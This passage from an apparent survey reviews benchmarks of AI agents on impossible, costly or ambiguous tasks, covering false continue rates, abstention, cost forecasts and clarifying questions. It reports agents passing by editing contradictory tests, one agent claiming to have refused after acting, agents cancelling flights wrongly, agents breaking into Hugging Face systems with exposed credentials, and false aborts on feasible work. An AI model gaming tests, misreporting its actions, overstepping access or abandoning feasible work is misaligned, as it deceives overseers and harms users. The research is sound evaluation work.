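| Measure | What it counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Everything the model reads and writes | Includes necessary work |
| Tokens on failed runs | Text used without an accepted result | Includes reasonable attempts and omits waste in successful runs |
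| Cost per solved task | All spending divided by the number of solved tasks | Can improve when an agent abandons feasible tasks |
| Wall-clock time | How long a run takes | Depends on model speed, queues and parallel work |
| Removable output | Text that a judge considers unnecessary | Omits plausible retries on infeasible tasks |

Dollar costs also change with prices. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80 per cent after its release, which would make the same run look far less wasteful. Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the best combinations of accuracy and token use on three of eight benchmarks, but on only one when they measured dollars instead of tokens. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, lacks the detail needed to track what each evaluation cost.

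Run times can be just as misleading. Kapoor and colleagues caution against relying on their timing data because they ran many agents in parallel, and providers' rate limits may have delayed some of them. Anthropic offers a fast mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as quickly, which shortens a run without removing any steps. In *SREGym*, one agent used fewer tokens when distracting faults were added, but it often ran out of time before finishing, so the lower count did not reflect better efficiency.

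False aborts can improve the figures. Suppose two agents each receive 100 repair tasks, 40 of them infeasible. The first spends $1 on every task and solves all 60 feasible ones. The second recognises the 40 infeasible tasks and stops after spending $0.20 on each, but it also gives up on ten feasible tasks after spending the same amount on each.

The first agent costs $100 in total, or $1.67 per solved task, and spends $40 on failures. The second costs $60, or $1.20 per solved task, and spends $10 on failures. The second agent does better on all three figures but solves ten fewer tasks. The first agent solves those ten for an extra $40, so it is the better choice if a solved task is worth more than $4.

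## Experiments with tasks that cannot be done

Recorded runs show what resources an agent used on a task, but they rarely show whether it should have stopped, because nobody can tell from a failed run whether ten more steps would have solved the problem. Researchers therefore take a task that agents can do and make it impossible, so they know in advance that the agent should recognise the obstacle and stop. They use the unchanged task to check whether the agent also stops when it should continue.

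### How FeasiGen makes a task impossible

Cheng and colleagues' procedure, FeasiGen, starts with 2,327 tasks from four public collections. BFCL, StableToolBench and API-Bank mostly test whether a model can call the right functions, while in τ-bench an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline. Each task comes with a fixed list of tools, so the agent cannot look for others.

Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt the tasks, and the procedure keeps the records of successful runs. It then finds the tools that appear in every successful run of a task. Suppose the task is to book a flight. One model looks up the customer, searches for flights and makes the booking. Another only searches and books, and a third also checks the weather. All three used the search tool and the booking tool, so FeasiGen treats these two as critical and removes them. If *T* is the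 full list of tools and *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the sets of tools used in the three runs, the agent under test receives

*T*′ = *T* \ (*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃)

which is the full list without the tools common to all three runs. The procedure produced 1,036 infeasible tasks.

Three models may all use a tool because they share a preference for it, even if the task doesn't need it. Two people with experience of building agents therefore checked whether the remaining tools could still do the job in a sample of 283 tasks. They confirmed 268 (94.7 per cent) as infeasible. In eight of the other 15, an equivalent tool remained. For example, the procedure had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have supplied. The checkers recorded no clear reason for the last five.

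If the sample is representative, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks were still feasible, and an agent was right to continue with them. GPT-5.5 went ahead on 223 tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 678, so mislabelled tasks could account for at most about a quarter of GPT-5.5's apparent errors and about 8 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's.

### How often the agents went ahead

The table gives each model's false continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks on which it went ahead. The average weights the four collections equally. The last two columns compare the tokens a model used when it stopped correctly with those it used when it went ahead.

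| Model | False continue rate, average | False continue rate, τ-bench | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 78.5% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
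| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 86.0% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 91.6% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

The models that completed the most tasks were not always the best at recognising impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average success rate on the original tasks, 59.6 per cent, but went ahead on more than half of the infeasible ones. GPT-5.5 averaged 51.1 per cent on the original tasks but went ahead on infeasible ones least often.

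The models differed most on τ-bench. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its longer chains of tool calls and back-and-forth with a customer make a missing capability harder to spot. Even when every tool was available, no model completed more than 25.5 per cent of the τ-bench tasks.

Agents used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens when they went ahead as when they stopped. The two averages cover different tasks, and the tasks where agents went ahead may have been longer anyway, so the ratio only approximates the saving from a correct decision. The amounts are also small. For Qwen3.5-9B, which had the largest ratio, the difference was about 7,100 tokens, or 1.4 cents at the Claude Sonnet 5.5 input price used earlier. A coding agent can read more than that in a single step.

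### What the false continue rate measures

The standing instructions in this experiment told the agents to check, before doing anything else, whether they had the tools the task required. If a tool was missing, they had to reply STOP and name it. The instructions also ruled out workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. The results therefore show how well a model recognises an impossible task when asked to look for one. An agent without these instructions would probably attempt impossible tasks more often, but the experiment does not test this.

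The agents also had all the evidence they needed before their first step, because they could compare the request with the list of tools. An agent repairing software usually has to start work before it finds the obstacle.

The false continuations in this experiment were short, at most ten turns, and some produced correct answers. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which they had classed the agent's answer as correct despite the missing tools. In 91 of them, the model had given a final answer without calling any required tool. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from these public collections during training. Some answers may also have been general knowledge, such as the meaning of a word when the dictionary is missing. A user might be happy with such an answer, even though the instructions forbade it.

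It is unclear how many of the answers were right. For every model and collection, the paper's count of infeasible tasks "correctly completed" equals the number of tasks on which the model went ahead. Yet the paper describes those runs as failures when it calculates how many tokens they used. The count probably includes every false continuation, regardless of the answer's quality.

Wording affects the score as well. A run counts as stopped only if the final reply contains STOP or an equivalent statement, such as that the required tool is unavailable. A model that calls no tools but suggests outside services the user could try is therefore not counted as stopping, even though it has hardly kept working on the task. Llama-3.1-405B often did something similar. When it called no tools, it explicitly refused only 63 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 88 per cent for the smaller 70B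 version.

False aborts are harder to find in the results. A model that stopped too readily would complete fewer of the original tasks, but the success rate counts those cases together with ordinary failures. A gap between the construction and evaluation results suggests that there may have been many. The construction procedure is supposed to keep only tasks that all three of its models completed, and it kept 107 of the 165 τ-bench tasks. In the evaluation, GPT-5.5, one of the three, completed only 19.4 per cent of the 165, or about 32. The instruction to stop may have led it to reject feasible tasks, but a looser test of success during construction, or repeated attempts, would also explain the gap.

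### Reasoning and planning before acting

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models perform better when they reason at length before replying. Turning on reasoning lowered the false continue rate from 75.7 to 61.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B. For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose slightly, from 40.0 to 44.7 per cent. Nearly all of that increase came from StableToolBench, where replies with reasoning tended to contain elaborate suggestions, while replies without it briefly stated that the model had no suitable tool.

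They also divided the work between two models. A planner breaks a task into parts and identifies the capabilities the task needs, and an executor then calls the tools. The eight pairs they tested had false continue rates between 2.6 and 19.6 per cent. The choice of planner mattered most. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead on 57.8 per cent of infeasible tasks when working alone, but on only 2.6 or 4.1 per cent when it planned for another model.

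The paper's summary describes this as a fall in the average rate from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent, but the first figure is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and the second is for a single pair, in which GPT-5.5 plans and DeepSeek-V4-Pro executes.

The more serious gap is that the pairs attempted only infeasible tasks, so the experiment did not measure their false aborts. Cheng and colleagues report a combined score for feasible and infeasible tasks, but for the feasible half they use the success rate that the executor achieved on its own. The score would be the same even if the planner wrongly rejected half of the feasible tasks. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the pairs are better at telling the two kinds of task apart or just stop more often.

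### Tasks with no possible plan

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses tasks written in a formal planning language, so a computer can check whether each one is impossible. This removes the doubt that remains after a hand check. The model receives only a description in ordinary English.

Formally, a task consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has conditions. For example, a robot can pick up a ball only if one of its grippers is free. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's conditions met when it is taken. A task is unsolvable if no valid plan of any length exists.

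The benchmark has 50 tasks in five settings: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning traffic to computer servers and placing hospital patients. Ten are unsolvable because of a small change. In one delivery task, for example, the destination city has lost its only truck. The models had to write a complete plan in advance or, in a separate test, act step by step through tools, and in both tests they could declare the task unsolvable.

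The models declared the task impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, or 8.9 per cent. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a model wrongly declared the task impossible only once. Across the nine prompting methods and agent designs, the most successful combinations recognised only four of the ten unsolvable tasks. When a second call to the same model reviewed every action, the models recognised none.

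The choice of models limits what these results show about current agents. The experiments used mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from early 2025. The researchers chose models not trained to reason at length because the methods they were testing were designed for such models. They cite an earlier study in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable block-stacking tasks.

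The 360 attempts also cover only ten different tasks. The models made 22 correct declarations in advance, 13 of them in 24 attempts at a single task in which the robot can never pick up a ball. The other nine came from 216 attempts at the remaining nine tasks. Being unable to pick up the ball blocks the first useful action, much as a missing tool does. In other tasks, a model may have to work through several actions before it can tell that the goal is unreachable.

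The step-by-step test can't show how long an agent would have kept trying, because it ended the attempt as soon as the agent took an action whose conditions were not met. About nine in ten of the missed cases ended this way. In these cases the agent took the illegal action early on, usually without first checking the current state. An ordinary scaffold would have returned an error message, and the agent could have continued.

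### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and abstain from the other, and the two differ in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools. In one pair, a user asks for a briefing on a policy document, but only if the approved version is from 2024. In the altered task, the year is 2024 in the file but 2025 in the official registry. The agent should point out the discrepancy and not write the briefing.

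An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 per cent.

Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 59.5 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. The average was 45.7 per cent. Models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1 per cent of those they should decline. The failures on feasible tasks were not necessarily all false aborts, because an agent can also fail by making a mistake.

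The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5 per cent of the tasks it should complete and 65.4 per cent of those it should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks it should decline (79.0 per cent) than on those it should complete (76.5 per cent). Operators might prefer Opus if they worry more about wasted or harmful actions, and Gemini if they worry more about abandoned work.

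Besides infeasibility, the reasons for abstaining include missing or ambiguous instructions, and actions that the agent could carry out but should confirm first because they are so risky. Missing tools were the easiest of the eight categories, with an average of 67 per cent of pairs correct, and conflicting evidence was the hardest, at 28 per cent. FeasiGen therefore tests a relatively easy kind of recognition, and its false continue rates may understate the problem in tasks where the obstacle is less visible.

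Three models appear in both studies, so their results can be roughly compared. GPT-OSS-120B failed to abstain on 18 per cent of the missing-tool pairs whose feasible task it completed, compared with 22 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 43 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their false continue rates in FeasiGen were 24, 24 and 55 per cent, respectively. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse than the other two on both tests, which were built independently.

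Some obstacles appear only after the agent starts work, such as a tool that fails or two sources that disagree. In 74 per cent of the failures involving these obstacles, a tool had already returned the crucial information and the agent went ahead anyway. Telling agents to gather more information before acting would not have helped in those cases.

When a critical tool failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 abstained in every pair whose feasible task they completed, while DeepSeek V3.2 abstained in only 31 per cent of such pairs. Agents can therefore learn to give up when a critical tool breaks, but being able to complete tasks does not guarantee that they will. Within a model, success on one task in a pair was nearly unrelated to success on the other.

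Abstaining correctly requires an explicit refusal or a question to the user. In 17.8 per cent of the runs that called for abstention, the agent didn't take the critical action but never said it was declining. Liu and colleagues count these as failures, because the user can't tell what happened. In a further 2.6 per cent, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

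The benchmark has weaknesses. Language models wrote the tasks and the software environments, although three people reviewed 100 pairs and each rated at least 94 per cent of them as well designed. Each model attempted every task only once. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged the agents' final replies.

### Tests that contradict the request

A software task can be impossible because its tests conflict with the user's request. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one version, a test requires the same input to produce two different results. The agents were told to follow the written request, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test. An agent could pass only by breaking these rules, for instance by editing the test.

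The study counts how often agents passed, so it does not directly show how often they reported the contradiction. GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the contradictory tasks, but the other 46 per cent may include runs in which it kept trying and failed. The closest thing to a measure of reporting comes from tests in which agents could end the run at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. With this option, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

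These drops suggest that GPT-5 and o3 often recognised the contradiction and would report it if given an easy way. In the original setup, the scaffold returned failed submissions with feedback and required the agent to continue for a fixed number of turns, so part of the models' apparent unwillingness to stop may have come from the scaffold. Performance on the unaltered tasks fell only slightly with the new option, so these 2025 models did not often use it to avoid feasible tasks.

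Giving agents an option to stop can also lead them to leave necessary work undone. The 2026 paper *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested agents on reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Even strong agents frequently edited the correct code. Explicitly allowing them to abstain reduced these edits, but the agents then also left partly fixed code alone when it still needed repair. The planner–executor pairs in FeasiGen could have the same fault without it affecting their scores.

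### Different meanings of stopping correctly

The four studies of impossible or inadvisable tasks each use a different rule, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Why the agent should stop | What counts as correct | Check for false aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A required tool is missing | The final reply contains STOP or equivalent words | Mixed with other failures for single agents, absent for pairs |
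| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | No sequence of allowed actions reaches the goal | The model declares the task unsolvable | Direct count on solvable tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | One detail makes the action wrong, risky or impossible | The agent refuses or asks, and has not taken the critical action | A matching feasible task, though other mistakes also count |
| Zhong and colleagues | The tests contradict the request | The agent does not pass the tests | Success on the unaltered tasks |

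If an agent meets an obstacle and ends its run without explanation, Cheng and colleagues would record a false continuation, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues a missed unsolvable task, and Liu and colleagues a failure to abstain. Zhong and colleagues would count it as good behaviour because the agent did not cheat. However the run is scored, the operator would save the same number of tokens but would not know that the task needs a different tool or a corrected test.

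Cheng and colleagues would give full credit to an agent that tries for eight turns and then correctly reports the obstacle, just as they would to one that stopped immediately. The extra turns would appear only in the token count. Whether an agent can foresee running out of tokens is a separate question, because a task that is feasible in principle can still need more tokens than the budget allows.

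## Experiments on whether agents foresee cost and failure

An agent that keeps working on a doomed run may not foresee the failure, or it may foresee it and carry on anyway. In the first case the agent needs better forecasts, while in the second it needs a way to act on its forecast and stop. Researchers try to tell the two apart by asking a model for a forecast and comparing it with what happened in the run.

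### Forecasting the cost before starting

Bai and colleagues asked the eight models in their coding study to predict how many tokens they would need for each of the 500 tasks. The models could open files and run existing tests, but they had to submit an estimate instead of a fix. Each model made three predictions per task.

The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the predictions accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation. Every model systematically underestimated its token use, especially for input tokens, where predictions stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions.

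The instructions contained a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have biased the answers towards that figure. Without the example, only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. These two models then underestimated by more, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example does not explain the low estimates.

Forecasting took Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 more than twice as many tokens as the task itself, but it took GPT-5.2 less than 6 per cent as many. A forecast of this quality that uses few tokens could warn an operator that a task is likely to be expensive. It is only weak evidence of whether the agent can foresee failure, because the agent was instructed to predict the cost of completing the task, not its chance of completing it.

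### Asking again at every step

BAGEN, the replay study by Lin and colleagues, covers both cost and failure. After recording a complete run, the researchers show the same model the record up to the end of the first step, with a summary of what the run has used so far, and ask how much more it needs to finish within a given limit. The model answers with a range or "impossible". They repeat this for every later step except the last, without showing the model what happened next. They ask these questions after the run because answering them during it would use tokens too.

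A good range has to contain the true figure and be narrow enough to be useful. If the run succeeded and actually needed a further *R* tokens, a range from *L* to *H* scores

max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*) if *L* ≤ *R* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the run needed another 1,000 tokens:

| Prediction | Contains 1,000? | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | Yes | 100 | 0.9 |
| 800 to 1,200 | Yes | 400 | 0.6 |
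| 400 to 1,500 | Yes | 1,100 | 0 |
| 600 to 900 | No | 300 | 0 |
| "Impossible" | – | – | 0 |

The study used four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, the coding tasks described earlier, with up to 160 turns and a token limit based on each model's median budget
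- Warehouse, a simulated supply business with limits on spending, time and storage space

The five models were Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each produced 64 coding runs and 128 runs in each of the other three environments. The paper reports 2,000 to 3,000 predictions per model in each environment, but its detailed counts suggest that this is closer to each model's total across all four.

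### Late and optimistic predictions

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. Even on successful runs, no model's ranges contained the true remaining cost much more than half the time, and on the coding tasks they did so only 6.5 to 44.3 per cent of the time.

When failed runs had used 60 per cent of their budget, more than 70 per cent of the predictions still described the task as finishable. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. This supports the view that agents do not foresee failure, at least until most of the budget is spent.

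Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at forecasting. Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation of about 0.35, but they describe it in one place as a correlation with how often the ranges were right, and in another as a correlation with how well the model predicted success or failure. Warehouse has no separate success rate, so either calculation can include at most 15 of the 20 combinations. With so few points, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

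In this study, "impossible" often means that the agent could not finish within the set limit, and it might have finished with a slightly larger one. The limits for Sokoban and Search-R1 are also tiny compared with ordinary agent work, where a single web page can take up 2,500 tokens. The models ran with little or no reasoning and could write at most 800 tokens per reply, so they may have forecast worse than they would in normal use.

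### What stopping at "impossible" would save

Lin and colleagues calculated that if the scaffold had ended each run the first time the model output "impossible", it would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Savings this large seem to conflict with the late recognition described above. One likely reason is that a run ends the first time the model answers "impossible," even if it would have changed its mind at the next step. Another is that much of the saving comes from Warehouse, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of failed runs in which the model never answered "impossible."

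| Model | Saved, all failed runs | Saved, coding only | Saved, Warehouse only | Failed runs never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 63% |

Warehouse is an odd basis for a stopping rule. The agent tries to make as much money as it can, so there is no natural point at which it has failed. The researchers created failures afterwards by pairing half of the recorded runs with a cash target or resource limits that those runs had not met, though the agent had never been trying to meet them.

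Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms, in which a model answered "impossible" during a run that succeeded. GPT-5.2 gave 176 of them. Each Warehouse run had about ten predictions, so these must have come from at least 18 of its 64 successful runs there. The rule would have ended more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's successful Warehouse runs. This loss isn't visible in the average across all environments.

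The coding results are more encouraging. None of the five models raised a false alarm, and four would have saved between a fifth and a half of the tokens in failed runs. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed coding runs, and the rule stopped 5 to 12 of them.

The value of a finished task determines whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half of them fail. Saving 64 per cent on the failures saves $32. If the rule also loses 4.2 successes, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about $7.60. This calculation leaves out the cost of questioning the model. Asking a question after every step makes the model read the whole record again, which roughly doubles the input tokens, although caching would make the second reading cheaper.

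### Training a small model to recognise failure

Lin and colleagues also tested whether training improves the forecasts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 794 examples from a simpler version of Sokoban, labelled with the correct answers. Its accuracy at telling finishable positions from hopeless ones rose from 25.5 per cent to about 90 per cent.

Half of the test positions were hopeless, so a model that always answered "impossible" would have scored 50 per cent. The untrained model scored only 25.5 per cent, probably because many of its answers were not in the required format. The improvement in judgement is therefore better measured from about 50 per cent.

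The researchers conclude that the small model already had the ability and needed only to learn the format. A simpler explanation, which the result doesn't rule out, is that the model learned during training which Sokoban positions and token counts usually end in failure. The transfer tests fit this explanation, since models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score. Training on the coding tasks themselves also worked badly. Accuracy was 28.9 per cent, and nearly half of the answers had an invalid format.

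Predicting the remaining cost was harder to teach. The best model trained by fine-tuning on examples and then with rewards produced ranges that contained the true figure 47 per cent of the time. When the researchers used rewards alone, the model learned to answer "impossible" to everything, so it caught every hopeless position but would also have abandoned every task it could have finished.

### Doubts that do not separate success from failure

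Asking for the chance of success without setting a budget avoids the problem of arbitrary limits. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, recorded three models attempting 100 difficult coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They asked a second copy of the same model to estimate the chance of success using the recording up to a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. They asked another copy for the same estimate, giving it only the task and the finished repair.

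| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% | Estimate from the finished repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models' estimates of their chance of success fell as the work went on, and Opus's ended up too low. The decline was a poor warning of failure because estimates fell almost as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Opus's estimates fell more in successful runs, by an average of 46 points compared with 38 in failed runs. Stopping Opus when its confidence dropped would therefore have ended good runs at least as readily as bad ones.

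Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a successful run received a higher estimate than a failed one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Three quarters of the way through a run, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 53 per cent, Opus 52 and Gemini 64. Estimates made before the work started were about as good, at 62, 64 and 53 per cent respectively. With only 100 tasks, most of these differences could be chance, but watching the run clearly did not improve the estimates as one would expect.

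These results are much less favourable to early stopping than BAGEN's coding results. The models and tasks differ, and calling a task "impossible" is a stronger claim than reporting a falling percentage, so models may do it only in clearer cases. In BAGEN, the model could also compare the tokens it had used with a stated limit, which is easier than judging whether a repair will work.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, whereas the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study became more doubtful. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but they made poor decisions because those estimates were too high. This is the most direct evidence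 that agents persist because they expect to succeed.

### Recognising an obstacle without stopping

The forecasts above mostly concern tasks that were hard or had a tight budget. A definite obstacle, such as a missing file, should be easier to recognise, but agents can miss even an obvious one. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that had to find a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago", although YouTube was founded in 2005. The agent sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling, without recognising that no such video could exist.

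*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave models single questions that lacked a necessary piece of information. Models trained to reason at length often identified the gap early, but they were slow to settle on that judgement and kept writing. Their answers were two to four times as long as their answers to well-defined questions.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in agent runs. The researchers altered command-line tasks so that the right response was to abandon them. One altered task asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but there were only 26 in which it also formally abandoned the task, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result.

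The difference of 28 tasks may include runs in which the agent stopped but recorded the wrong reason, as well as runs in which it knowingly carried on. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since it was 43.8 percentage points in this evaluation but 21.9 in another on the same 64 tasks. Even the smaller gap means that the agent often recognised an obstacle but did not respond correctly.

Chen and colleagues connect their experiment to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to their summary of OpenAI's investigation, one agent acknowledged that using some exposed login details might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. That agent doubted whether it had permission, not whether the task was feasible, but OpenAI also listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed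 to the incident.

A correct answer to a researcher's question in BAGEN is therefore weak evidence that an agent would stop without being asked. The model only had to write "impossible" about a recorded run, whereas during a real run it would have had to raise the question itself and then act on the answer.

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with their behaviour in a related decision, whether to use a tool. The tests included 398 tasks, such as translation, that a model can do without one. When asked, GPT-5 correctly said that 94 per cent of these tasks needed no tool, but when it was free to act, it used no tool on only 59 per cent. GPT-4o said that only 24 per cent needed no tool, but used none on 46 per cent. A model's answers can therefore make its behaviour look better or worse than it is.

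*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested whether agents do unneeded work because they reason too little, giving GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. Raising reasoning effort from low to extra-high increased the share of runs in which the agent correctly left the code alone from 61.5 to 65.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the instructions had a larger effect.

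Chen and colleagues also got GPT-5.5 to act more often on what it recognised by changing only its scaffold. An automated search revised the scaffold, including its instructions and stopping behaviour. The share of command-line tasks that the model correctly abandoned rose from 45.3 to 93.8 per cent, though the search had selected the scaffold using those same tasks.

On new tasks in a simulated shop, a scaffold selected in the same way left the agent's score for abandoning impossible requests unchanged at 25 per cent, while its success on feasible requests fell from 59.4 to 28.1 per cent. A second search also rewarded the agent for completing feasible tasks. With the resulting scaffold, the agent still completed 59.4 per cent of the 32 feasible requests and wrongly abandoned none. It handled ten of the 32 impossible requests correctly, two more than with the first scaffold.

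## Experiments with unclear or misread instructions

Unlike a missing file or a refused command, a misread request may not produce an error message, because the agent's commands still work and its tests pass. Researchers therefore test whether agents ask the user to clarify, and how much the answer helps.

### One request with two readings

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete the inactive accounts from a customer database. The user means accounts that customers have closed, but the agent takes "inactive" to mean accounts with no login for a year, some of which customers still pay for.

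By step 3, the agent has found two columns in the database, one marking closed accounts and one recording the last login. This is a good moment to ask. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a step, as in the first section's example, the agent has read 36,000 tokens, which cost about 7 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price. None of the work is lost. A question at step 1 would have been slightly cheaper but less precise, because the agent did not yet know about the columns. It might also have been unnecessary, if a file in the project defines "inactive".

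By step 20, the agent has written a deletion script and tests, all based on the last login. It has read 580,000 tokens, which cost $1.16 without caching. If it gets an answer now, it can still complete the task correctly by keeping its backup and logging code and changing the rule that selects accounts. But about 34,000 tokens of work since step 3 remain in the context. Rereading them over another 30 steps adds about a million input tokens, unless the scaffold replaces them with a summary.

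At step 40, the agent runs the script on the live database, and paying customers lose their accounts. That is a bigger problem than the about $4 spent on tokens. If the agent asks a question after this point, the answer can only help repair the damage.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary, leaving out most code snippets and error messages. The agent received either the full report or the summary, and could ask questions of a second language model that had the full report and played the user. Ideally, the agent would ask questions whenever it received a summary and never when it received a full report.

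The table shows how often the agents failed to ask a question when given a summary (missed) and how often they asked one when given a full report (unneeded). The neutral instruction said the agent could ask if anything was unclear. The strong instruction said asking was critical to success.

| Model | Missed, neutral | Unneeded, neutral | Missed, strong | Unneeded, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
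| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strong instruction, only Sonnet 4 improved both at asking about incomplete reports and at not asking about complete ones. Llama asked about nearly every report and Qwen about none, so neither was distinguishing complete reports from incomplete ones. The test counted only questions asked in the first three turns. In a separate test, the Sonnet models tended to explore the code before asking, so some of the questions counted as missed may have come after the third turn.

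That separate test measured how much answers helped the agents, which received only summaries and had to ask at least one question. Their success rates rose by up to 74 per cent compared with runs on the same summaries without questions. Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama reached only 54 per cent. Because asking was compulsory, these figures don't measure how well the agents would do if they could decide for themselves whether to ask.

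### Asking by choice

In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agents decided for themselves whether to ask for missing details. The researchers removed one or two details from tasks in existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions, and compared the agents' success with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table covers the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 incomplete versions each. Success means that at least one of three attempts passed.

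| Model | MCP-Atlas, runs with a question | MCP-Atlas, success without and with tool | SWE-Bench Pro, runs with a question | SWE-Bench Pro, success without and with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
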